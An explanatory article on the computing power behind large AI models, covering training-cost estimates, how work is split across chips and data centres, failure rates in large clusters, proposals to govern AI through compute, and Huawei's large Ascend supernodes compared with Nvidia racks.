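# Computing power from linked chips and data centres, and what it means for measuring AI capability

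## What computing power is, and why one chip cannot supply it

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to do the arithmetic that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on. The largest AI models need so much of it that developers spread the work over many thousands of specialised chips. Fast networks join these chips inside racks, across buildings and increasingly between data centres. Many developers rent this hardware instead of owning it. What a company or country can do with its chips therefore also depends on the links, the software and the terms of access, which makes it hard to gauge AI capability by adding up hardware. Governments have tried something similar since the early 2020s, with export rules for chips and legal duties that apply above a set amount of compute.

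### Operations, rates and the movement of data

The basic unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures how fast hardware performs it. Papers often write "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the rate, but some use "FLOPS" for both, so readers may have to work out the meaning from context.

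An accelerator is a chip built for this arithmetic, and much of the literature uses Nvidia's H100 as its reference chip. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of How To Scale Your Model (Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), gives the H100's peak throughput on 16-bit numbers as about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or roughly 10¹⁵. Peak throughput is the rate the chip would reach if it never waited for data.

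A chip's rate depends on precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Fewer bits give a coarser number that takes less memory and less time to process. Nvidia lists 67 trillion operations a second for the H100 at 64 bits, 1,979 trillion at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. The 16-bit and 8-bit figures assume sparsity, a regular pattern of zeros that lets the chip skip half the work, so the rates for ordinary calculations are half those listed. Even after that correction, the same chip has several peak rates, the highest about thirty times the lowest. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. A developer who moves from 16 to 8 bits can therefore reach the same total in about half the time.

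Numbers also have to reach the circuits that multiply them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of fast memory beside the processor. Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection carries each second, and latency is the delay before a message arrives, however small the message. The bandwidth between this memory and the processor is 3.35 terabytes (3,350 GB) per second. Dividing the chip's peak rate by this bandwidth shows that an H100 has to perform about 300 operations for every byte it loads to use its full arithmetic capacity. Multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and summing the results takes only about half an operation per byte, according to How To Scale Your Model. Multiplying large tables of numbers, the main computation in a language model, can reach 300 if the chip uses each number many times after loading it.

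### Training, inference and the factor of six

A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that multiply a numerical form of the incoming text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which average about four characters of English in Meta's Llama 3 models. Training sets the weights by having the model predict the next token over a vast body of text and correcting it each time. Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

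The cost of both follows from what happens to a single weight. When a token passes forward through the model, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. Inference stops there. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how the error would change if each weight changed, and also how it would change with the inputs to each layer, so that the correction can travel further back. Each of these two calculations costs about as much as the forward pass. The total is then 6N per token, and over D training tokens:

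training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Kaplan and colleagues set out this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), used the same reasoning. The estimate is still in use, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls it the standard approximation. *UberWeb* also covers mixture-of-experts models, a common design that routes each token through only some of the model's parameters. For these models, N counts only the parameters active for each token.

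The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with those before it. *CWM* (2025), a Meta paper on a code-writing model, derives the missing term as 6 × S × d × L operations per token, where S is the number of tokens the model handles at once, d the width of its internal representation and L the number of layers. For the largest Llama 3 model, this term is about 4% of 6N when S is 8,192 and two thirds of 6N when S is 131,072. The formula therefore works well for ordinary training but substantially underestimates the computation for very long texts.

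Published totals fit the rule closely. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, 6ND gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and the table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³. This match is weak evidence for the rule, because OpenAI calculated its own totals for GPT-3 with the same multiplication. A more independent method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran and the rate of computation they sustained. The European Commission accepts either method if the developer judges the result accurate to within 30%. 6ND covers only the main training run, so it leaves out the computing power used for later tuning, generating artificial training data and abandoned experiments.

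### A worked case

Under the rule, training a model of 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One H100 has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If 40% of this does useful model arithmetic, a share known as utilisation, the chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (chips lose much of the rest while they wait for data). Training would then take 9 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 2,850 years. A chip ten times as fast would still take 285 years. At the same utilisation, 16,000 H100s would take about 65 days.

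These figures are close to those of a real training run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a model of 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and up to 16,384 H100s. In the main configuration, each chip sustained about 400 trillion operations a second, a utilisation of 41%. At that rate, 16,384 chips running without interruption would finish in 67 days.

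The model is also too large for one chip's memory. At two bytes for each 16-bit weight, 400 billion weights take up 800 GB, ten times the memory of an H100. Training takes much more memory, because the chips must also hold the corrections to each weight, the running records of the procedure that applies them, and intermediate results. Meta accumulated the corrections as 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each, so 400 billion of them would take up another 1,600 GB. In principle, a single chip could fetch the model piece by piece from its server's main memory, but Nvidia rates that connection at 128 GB a second, about a twenty-sixth of the bandwidth of the chip's own memory.

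Inference needs far less arithmetic per token but runs into the same limit. Our model needs 8 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token, which ten H100s at their peak rate could do in less than a tenth of a millisecond. But the chips also have to read all 800 GB of weights from memory, which takes about 24 milliseconds, some 300 times as long. Operators compensate by processing many requests together, so that the chips use each weight for hundreds of tokens every time they read it from memory. Long inputs add computation because of attention. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) describes an experiment in which 128 H100s took 77 seconds to read a single input of a million tokens with the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Attention took about five times as many operations as the calculations with the weights.

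Popular models answer so many requests that their total inference compute becomes large. Each token takes 6N operations in training and 2N in inference, so inference compute overtakes training compute once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, or 45 trillion in this example. Google estimated that inference took 60% of the energy it used for machine learning in 2019, 2020 and 2021, before chatbots were widely used.

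Developers therefore join chips at several levels, and as the groups get larger, the connections between chips usually carry less data and have longer delays. The smallest level is the package, which buyers think of as the chip and which holds one or more pieces of silicon together with their memory. Very fast links join several packages into a scale-up domain, a group that works almost as one machine. In Meta's Llama 3 servers, this group was eight H100s linked by NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, which carries 900 GB a second per chip, counting both directions. A data-centre network then joins these groups into a cluster, whose accelerators can all share one job. Meta's network carried 400 gigabits a second between chips, which is 50 GB each way and about a ninth of NVLink's rate, with delays of up to tens of microseconds. Long-distance fibre connects clusters at different sites, and a developer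 can train one model across them.

### Why governments took an interest

Hwang argued in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that policy papers treated better hardware merely as a means to faster progress and overlooked how it shapes AI's effects on society. Sastry, Heim and seventeen colleagues from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes made the full case for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

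Their case depends on two claims, that compute matters for what AI can do and that a government can get hold of it. To support the first, they point to the growth in compute. The amount used to train notable systems had doubled about every six months and multiplied by 350 million in thirteen years, while computation per dollar had doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more and building larger clusters, and the resulting systems were reliably more capable.

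A large stock of AI chips is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the buildings that house such machines can cover several football fields and need permits and a power supply. Whoever possesses a chip can also stop others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary, and only one user can occupy it at a time. By contrast, anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they are public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA, an encryption method. Chips are also easier to measure than researchers' talent, because they can be counted and have published specifications.

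Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence notes in its summary of the report that some steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, while the controlled goods on the nuclear suppliers' list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of all high-end chips in 2022, so a regulator could monitor them closely without also tracking the chips in phones and game consoles.

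Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, suggest that a government could use computing power to influence AI by having cloud companies report very large jobs, giving public researchers access to machines, or limiting what particular buyers can do. They also suggest that exporters could sell chips that connect at high speed to only a small number of others. This would make the largest training runs harder while leaving modest uses open, but no such chip existed when they wrote.

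The same people list many objections to their own proposal. Close monitoring of computing threatens privacy and trade secrets, and central control over a scarce resource invites abuse by whoever holds it. Finding a data centre does not reveal what runs inside. Some dangerous models may be small. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP, hundreds of times less than the worked example above. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute that any given ability requires. Heim and colleagues reply that the most capable models at any moment will still come from the few developers with the most compute, as long as greater scale keeps improving models. That is a reasonable answer for a regulator worried about the leading developers, but a weak one for a regulator worried about a particular dangerous ability, because that ability will eventually require little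 compute.

In 2024 it was natural to think of computing power in terms of chips and single large clusters. The US executive order of October 2023, which a new order revoked in January 2025, asked for reports on clusters only if they were inside one data centre. Sastry and colleagues defined a cluster more broadly, as any compute that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. But they noted that developers usually kept clusters in one place because of communication overhead. They added in a footnote that large training runs might become harder to detect if developers learned to spread them over many data centres.

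By 2026 the point in that footnote had become central to the discussion. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still bases the case for governing compute on its being detectable, excludable and quantifiable, but he counts distributed training among the main threats to that case and thinks the period in which a few firms make all the advanced chips is ending. He adds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that a customer whom one cloud provider turns away can split the job among several others.

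## How chips are joined within a building, and what is lost

To train a model on thousands of chips, engineers have to divide the work among them. There are four main ways to do this, and the choice determines how much data crosses each link and how often.

### Four ways to divide a model

In each training step, the cluster processes a batch of text, usually millions of tokens, and calculates the gradient, which gives the correction for each weight. It then updates the weights and starts on the next batch.

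Data parallelism splits each batch of text among several groups of chips, each holding a complete copy of the model, called a replica. The groups communicate once per step, when they add up their gradients so that every replica makes the same correction. This exchange is large because it covers every weight in the model, but it can tolerate some delay.

Tensor parallelism splits individual tables of weights across chips. Each chip holds a slice of every table in its layers and calculates only part of each result, so the chips have to add their parts together before the next layer can start. This happens in every layer, both forward and backward. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives figures for Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, that show how fast the links need to be. Under the paper's assumptions, one of the model's matrix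 multiplications takes about a millisecond on an A100, the H100's predecessor. Two in a row produce about 50 megabytes (MB) of results, and each chip has to receive about 88 MB to add these up across eight chips. That would take 1.8 milliseconds over a network link of 50 GB a second, nearly as long as the two multiplications. It takes 0.3 milliseconds over the A100's NVLink, which carries 300 GB a second each way. Engineers therefore try to keep tensor parallelism inside the scale-up domain.

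Pipeline parallelism splits the model by depth. Each chip, or small group of chips, holds a run of consecutive layers and passes its results to the holder of the next run, as on an assembly line. Little data crosses each boundary (the same 50 MB in the Falcon example), so an ordinary network link will do. The drawback is idle time, because the last stage has no work until the first results reach it. Engineers reduce this by cutting the batch into smaller pieces, called microbatches, so that all the stages can work at once on different pieces. With p stages and m microbatches, the idle share of the time is

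(p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

A pipeline of eight stages is idle 47% of the time with eight microbatches and about 10% of the time with 64. But a chip has to read its weights from memory again for every microbatch, so very small microbatches also waste time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe two refinements. One gives each chip several separate runs of layers, which reduces the idle time but adds messages. The other postpones calculations that no other stage needs yet and does them when the chip would otherwise be idle. This can eliminate the idle time, but it needs about twice the memory.

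Mixture-of-experts models have separate blocks of parameters, called experts, that they use selectively. Expert parallelism places different experts on different chips. In almost every layer, the intermediate result for each token has to travel to the chip that holds its expert. Each message is small, but its destination depends on the text, so any chip may need to reach any other at short notice. Expert parallelism works best when many chips share fast links.

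Large training runs combine these methods. For example, 16,384 chips could form 128 replicas of 128 chips each. Each replica would be divided into 16 pipeline stages, with each stage split across eight chips.

### Fast domains and the network between them

The main scale-up domains of 2026 are much larger than Meta's eight-chip Llama 3 servers. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack joins 72 Rubin chips, the company's newest. Nvidia rates each chip's NVLink connection at 3 terabytes (TB) a second. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Nvidia lowered this figure from 3.6 without announcing the change. The German site Hardwareluxx reports in *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* that the main problem was keeping the electrical signals clean at the planned frequency.

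AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* lists 72 chips and a total bandwidth of 260 TB a second for its Helios rack, which connects chips using open standards rather than a proprietary AMD link. Fierce Network's *AMD's Helios bets AI networking on open Ethernet* (2026) notes that key networking performance figures come from AMD's simulations. ITPro's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026) describes Helios as entering production, but The Next Web expects mass production only from the second quarter of 2027.

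Amazon's cloud division, AWS, connects 144 of its Trainium3 chips, across 36 servers, through two levels of switches. Google connects up to 9,600 of its TPU 8t training chips in one pod, with 19.2 terabits (2.4 TB) a second of scale-up bandwidth per chip, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*.

| System | Chips in one domain | Link speed per chip (TB/s) | Total (TB/s) |
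|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 server | 8 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 3 | 216 |
| AMD Helios | 72 | 3.6 | 260 |
| Amazon Trainium3 UltraServer | 144 | 2 | 288 |
| Google TPU 8t pod | up to 9,600 | 2.4 | about 23,000 |

The comparison is rough, because Nvidia counts traffic in both directions and other makers may not. The totals also don't show how many other chips a message must pass through, which may be several in a domain of thousands. AWS replaced a grid, in which chips connected directly only to their neighbours, with switches that it says suit mixture-of-experts models, where any chip may need to exchange data with any other. Google Cloud advertises that the network for its inference chip, the TPU 8i, cuts the largest number of hops between any two chips (the network's diameter) by more than half. Huawei also builds very large domains, using weaker chips.

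Chips exchange data much more slowly outside the domain. A Rubin chip connects to the wider network at 0.45 TB a second, about a seventh of its NVLink rate, and a chip in AMD's rack connects at about a sixth of its scale-up rate. A TPU 8t connects at 400 gigabits (50 GB) a second, about one forty-eighth of its rate within the pod, but it needs the outside network less often because its pod contains so many chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Google's network can join up to 134,000 of these chips in one data centre.

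The wider network also has fast and slow parts. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that Meta built for clusters so large that they fill several neighbouring buildings. Racks are grouped into zones, each building contains several zones, and a mesh of links joins the buildings. Compared with a message within a rack, a message takes 7 times as long to reach another rack in the same zone, 15 times as long to reach another zone, and 30 times as long to reach another building. The links between zones and between buildings also have about 36% of the capacity that the chips would need if they all sent data across at full speed.

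Meta therefore keeps each replica inside one zone or building, so only the gradient exchange crosses the slower links. Even on a small cluster, a job on 512 GPUs can run two to three times slower if servers are assigned at random, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

### One exchange of gradients

The 400-billion-parameter model from the worked case has 800 GB of gradients if each takes two bytes. The replicas can add up their gradients by passing them around a ring. With four replicas, each one cuts its gradients into four parts and sends one part to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After three rounds, every replica holds the finished total for one part, and three more rounds carry these totals to the others. Each replica receives 600 GB in each set of three rounds, or 1,200 GB in all. With more replicas, this amount approaches 1,600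 GB, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that the chips cannot reduce this traffic unless the network does some of the adding. Switches that can add numbers roughly halve the traffic, and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes circuits that do this in Nvidia's newest rack.

If one link had to carry everything at 400 gigabits (50 GB) a second, the exchange would take

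2 × 800 / 50 = 32 seconds

Nvidia's B200, from the generation between the H100 and Rubin, would take 1.8 seconds at 900 GB a second in each direction. An H100, with half that speed, would need 3.6 seconds.

At 40% utilisation, 16,384 H100s take about 6 seconds to do the arithmetic for a batch of 16 million tokens. If they then stopped for 32 seconds, they would be idle more than four fifths of the time.

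In practice, the traffic is split across many links. In the arrangement with 128 chips per replica, each chip holds 1/128 of the weights, or 6.25 GB, and exchanges gradients only with the chips that hold the same part in other replicas. These exchanges all run at once, and each takes 2 × 6.25 / 50 = 0.25 seconds.

Chips can also avoid most of that quarter-second delay by exchanging gradients while they compute. The backward pass starts with the last layer, so the chips can send the gradients for the last layers while still working on the earlier ones. The backward pass is about two thirds of the arithmetic, or 4 seconds here, which is long enough to complete the exchange even if congestion makes it three times slower. Meta's system overlaps the two and uses only 2 of the H100's 132 processing units for the exchange. Communication that cannot overlap with computation is called exposed communication.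 Tensor parallelism causes more of it, because the next layer cannot begin without the combined result.

### Useful throughput

A cluster's useful output is

useful throughput = number of chips × peak throughput × utilisation

Engineers call this measure "model FLOPs utilisation", or MFU. They calculate it by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations each token requires, then dividing by the hardware's peak rate. Conventions for counting operations differ slightly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* counts twice as many operations for attention as the formula in *CWM*, so two teams could report different figures for the same run, especially with long texts.

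The guide gives rules of thumb for two of the losses. The loss to communication is 10–15% on 64 GPUs when the chips also split the storage of the weights, and a four-stage pipeline is idle 15–25% of the time. By the formula above, that idle time corresponds to 9–17 microbatches. If both losses are mid-range, about 70% of the peak remains. The guide's target is just above 40%, however, so the target evidently allows for large losses inside the chip as well.

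Chips lose some computing time waiting for data from memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that an H100 multiplying square tables of 8-bit numbers needs tables of at least about 900 by 900 to stay busy. Dividing the work among more chips makes each chip's tables smaller, so adding chips can slow each one down even when the network is perfect.

Meta's 41% for Llama 3 is therefore close to what engineers aim for. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, reports that ByteDance's MegaScale system reached 55.2% on 12,288 GPUs with a model of 175 billion parameters. A smaller model is easier to divide, so better engineering may not be the reason for the gap.

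### Failures

MFU is usually measured while a cluster is running, so it leaves out time lost to failures. In ordinary synchronous training, every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next. If one breaks, they all stop and return to the last saved copy of the model. Multiplying MFU by effective training time, the share of time in which training makes progress, accounts for this loss.

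The Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and hardware caused 78% of them. Automatic recovery still kept effective training time above 90%, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. *Mycroft* (2025), a paper on tracing such faults, cites a failure every 45 minutes at Microsoft and at least one a day at ByteDance. These rates are hard to compare without knowing the size of each cluster.

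Salpekar and colleagues report newer figures from Meta, where a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per thousand servers and an effective training time of 95% to 97%. The equivalent interruption rate for Llama 3 works out at about 3.8, so better hardware or management had cut the rate by roughly 40%. Faulty memory had become the most common cause, at 23% of interruptions, after Meta reduced faults in the chips' arithmetic circuits. Network switches and cables caused only 5%.

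A chip can return wrong numbers without reporting an error, a fault called silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while training its Gemini models. Meta traced 37 interruptions from such errors to seven servers, and some of the searches took several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

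Salpekar and colleagues report that when Meta trained on about 100,000 GPUs, a failure occurred every 18 minutes and recovery took up to 10 minutes, which leaves as little as 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%. Recovery takes longer in larger clusters, partly because the chips have to reconnect, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The 18-minute figure is less certain, since the paper describes it as an estimate in one place and production data in another. With eight GPUs to a server, it also implies a failure rate per server nearly three times that of the 32,000-GPU job.

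If the figures are right and MFU stays the same, going from 32,000 GPUs to 100,000 multiplies the hardware by about three but useful throughput by only 1.4.

Meta divides the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, so that when a part fails, only the replica containing it restarts and the others keep training. When the restarted replica is ready, it copies the current weights from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero for one step, which brings it back in sync. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised effective training time to 80%. At that rate, going from 32,000 to 98,000 GPUs would multiply useful throughput by about 2.6. Meta could run only one test at this scale. It checked the effect on the model's quality with just 256 GPUs and found no significant harm.

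### Is there a limit to the size of one training run?

These losses suggest that adding chips could at some point stop being worthwhile. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that, with 2024 hardware, utilisation would start to fall in training runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is about 500 times the training compute of the largest Llama 3 model. They estimated that runs above about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP would be impossible on the same hardware.

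If a run has to finish in three months, a run with ten times the compute needs ten times as many chips. At 40% utilisation, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need more than six million H100s.

They also assume that developers follow the Chinchilla scaling law (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) and train on about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model without experts, training compute under the 6ND rule is then 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². A developer with a hundred times the compute would therefore train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text.

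The next premise concerns the batch. Steps have to follow one another, because each starts from the weights that the previous one produced. Larger batches would mean fewer steps and more work to share out, but they help only up to a point. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, and eventually extra accuracy hardly matters. In the formula they take from McCandlish and colleagues (2018), a step with batch size b achieves

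1 / (1 + c/b)

of the greatest possible improvement, where c is the critical batch size. A batch of size c achieves half, and doubling it achieves only two thirds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that c grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a million times the compute allows a batch only ten times as large.

A model's layers have to run in sequence, and larger models tend to have more of them. The work that chips can do at the same time therefore grows more slowly than the number of chips. As chips are added, each gets a smaller share of the work, until it spends much of its time waiting for memory or the network. In simulations, H100 clusters reach this point at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and clusters of the older A100 at 3 × 10²⁸. The H100 reaches it sooner because Nvidia sped up its arithmetic more than its links.

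Latency sets an upper limit on the size of a training run, and adding links or chips does not raise it. The paper puts the shortest possible time for one matrix multiplication and its communication at 9 microseconds. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs 400 of these in sequence for every step, which takes 3.6 milliseconds, so a three-month run has time for about 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens in each batch, that is about 9 quadrillion tokens, enough for a model of some 440 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

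The premise about batch size is the weakest. In the simplified version of the argument, the limit grows with the square of the batch size, so small changes in the assumption greatly affect the result. Under a rule from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the batch grows faster, with about the cube root of compute. This raises the lower limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though the paper considers this rather optimistic.

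Later evidence falls between the two rules. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a measured law in which the critical batch size grows with the number of training tokens to the power of 0.47. Under the Chinchilla rule, this means it grows as roughly the fourth root of compute. For Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens, the law gives about 36 million tokens per batch, nine times the paper's usual assumption. That would raise the limit about eightyfold if the number of layers stayed the same. However, this extrapolates far beyond the runs in *Language Models Improve*, which used at most 152 billion tokens.

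*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size rises quickly early in training, so developers can use larger batches for most of a run. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* that the original theory does not fit a newer way of scheduling the size of the corrections. The figure of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP therefore looks too low, but there is no settled theory for calculating a better one.

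Newer hardware has weakened the argument less than its headline speeds suggest. Larger scale-up domains help. In the paper's simulations, connecting every H100 at NVLink speed raises the lower limit twentyfold, and racks of 72 chips are a step in that direction. But a Rubin chip does about 4 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100 and 9 times as much 8-bit arithmetic, while its NVLink is 3.3 times as fast and its network connection 4.5 times as fast. The links have roughly kept pace with 16-bit arithmetic but have fallen behind 8-bit arithmetic by a factor of two or more. Nvidia's cut to Rubin's link speed in September 2026 widened that gap.

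The simulations also leave out failures, which the authors expected to be difficult but probably manageable. Meta's experience suggests this was a large omission. At its reported failure rate for 100,000 GPUs, a cluster of six million would lose a chip about every 18 seconds, while a training step in Meta's system takes about 20 seconds. Synchronous training with a full restart after each failure would make essentially no progress. A run of that size would therefore depend on methods like Meta's, which nobody has shown to work near that scale.

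## Can many weaker chips replace fewer strong ones? Huawei's supernodes

Large scale-up domains matter most to companies that cannot get the best chips. US export rules (covered in a later section) stop the Chinese company Huawei from using the most advanced foreign chip factories, so its Ascend accelerators are slower than Nvidia's. Huawei tries to make up the difference by joining far more chips with fast links. The Chinese industry calls a large scale-up domain a supernode, and Huawei sells its own as SuperPoDs.

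### CloudMatrix 384 against Nvidia's 72-chip rack

Huawei's 2025 CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, compares the system with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a 72-chip rack from the generation before Rubin. The totals below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, which relies on SemiAnalysis's estimates. A petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the 16-bit peak of one H100.

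| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit peak (petaFLOP/s) | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
| 16-bit peak per chip (petaFLOP/s) | 2.5 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Fast memory (TB) | 13.8 | 49.2 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 576 | 1,229 | 2.1 |
| Scale-up bandwidth, one direction (TB/s) | 65 | 134 | 2.1 |
| Power (kW) | 145 | 559 | 3.9 |
| Power per petaFLOP/s (kW) | 0.81 | 1.86 | 2.3 |

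One Ascend chip delivers 300 / 384 = 0.78 petaFLOP/s and one Nvidia chip delivers 180 / 72 = 2.5, so it takes 3.2 Ascends to match one Nvidia chip. Huawei's system has 5.3 times as many chips, which gives it two thirds more computing power in total. It also uses more power per petaFLOP/s, at 559 / 300 = 1.86 kW against 145 / 180 = 0.81 kW for Nvidia's. Patel and colleagues estimate a slightly larger gap, with Huawei's system using 4.1 times the total power and 2.5 times the power per operation. All these figures are estimates based on peak hardware performance, and nobody measured them on a running model.

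The Huawei system also has about 25% more link bandwidth per unit of computing power. This helps when engineers split a model across chips, although they have to split it into more pieces.

### What makes it one machine

The 384 chips sit in 48 servers of eight chips each, spread over 12 racks, with four more racks for switches. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Huawei and the company SiliconFlow, describes the network between the chips, called UnifiedBus, which has two levels of switches. Each server contains seven first-level switches, and each of these has 16 links to the second level. The second level has 112 switches with 48 ports each, one port for every server. Any two servers are therefore one second-level switch apart, and the links leaving a server can carry as much data as the links inside it.

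Zuo and colleagues report that when a chip communicates with one in another server instead of its own, it loses less than 3% of its bandwidth and the message takes less than a microsecond longer. In Meta's Llama 3 cluster, bandwidth fell to about a ninth once data left the eight-chip server. Because Huawei's supernode loses so little speed between servers, engineers can extend tensor and expert parallelism, which they normally keep inside one server or rack, across all 384 chips.

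Copper cables cannot carry such fast signals over the distance between 16 racks, so Huawei uses optical fibre. The system needs 6,912 transceivers, 18 per chip, to convert electrical signals to light and back. Nvidia announced its own 256-chip optical system in 2022 but never produced it because, according to Patel and colleagues, it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei accepted those drawbacks because it had no stronger chip to put in a smaller machine.

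UnifiedBus also gives all the machine's memory a common set of addresses. A chip can read directly from another server's memory, whereas an ordinary cluster has to package the data as network messages. During inference, a model stores intermediate results for the text it has processed. CloudMatrix can keep these in a shared pool that every chip can reach, so any free chip can continue any user's conversation. Mixture-of-experts models benefit too. Each 910C contains two pieces of silicon, or dies, and Zuo and colleagues spread the DeepSeek-R1 model over 320 dies so that each held one expert.

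Shared addressing is also how the Chinese industry now distinguishes a supernode from an ordinary cluster. A white paper released in July 2026 by Pengcheng Laboratory, the Global Computing Consortium and 38 participating organisations defines a supernode as a computing system whose nodes are tightly connected by an efficient protocol, share one set of memory addresses across physical machines, and behave logically as one computer (summarised in 陈, 2026, *一文看懂昇腾超节点*, a guide to Ascend supernodes). The definition suits Huawei's design well. It also addresses a complaint from the head of the computing provider Suanova that people think any large enough group of GPUs is a supernode (Cao, 2026, *Supernodes hold promise to break China's AI bottlenecks*).

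### Atlas 950 and Atlas 960

Huawei has since announced much larger machines. Published figures for them seem to conflict, mostly because it is unclear how many chips each figure covers. A machine's total peak is its number of chips multiplied by the peak of each chip, which at 8-bit precision is 1 petaFLOP/s for an Ascend 950 and 2 petaFLOP/s for an Ascend 960. An exaFLOP/s is a thousand petaFLOP/s.

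| System | Chips | 8-bit peak (exaFLOP/s) | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | about 0.6 | Deployed, with other 910C supernodes |
| Atlas 950, as shown in July 2026 | 1,024 | 1 | In commercial use; training version in testing |
| Atlas 950, full size | 8,192 | 8 | Announced in 2025 |
| Atlas 960, as shown in September 2026 | 4,096 | 8 | Planned for 2027 |
| Atlas 960, largest version | 15,488 | about 30 | Announced in 2025 |

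The full Atlas 950 fills 160 cabinets and about 1,000 square metres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025). iXBT's *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* (2026) describes the version with 1,024 chips but repeats Huawei's claim that the Atlas 950 has 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144, an earlier name for the 72-chip Vera Rubin rack. That claim fits only the full version, which has an 8-bit peak of 8 exaFLOP/s, compared with 1.2 exaFLOP/s for the Nvidia rack. The 1,024-chip version has slightly less computing power than one Nvidia rack.

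陈 gives the Atlas 960's maximum as 4,096 chips, while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* still cites 15,488. Huawei may have postponed the larger version. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives the first quarter of 2027 for the 960DT, the training chip, so the smaller version is due earlier than planned.

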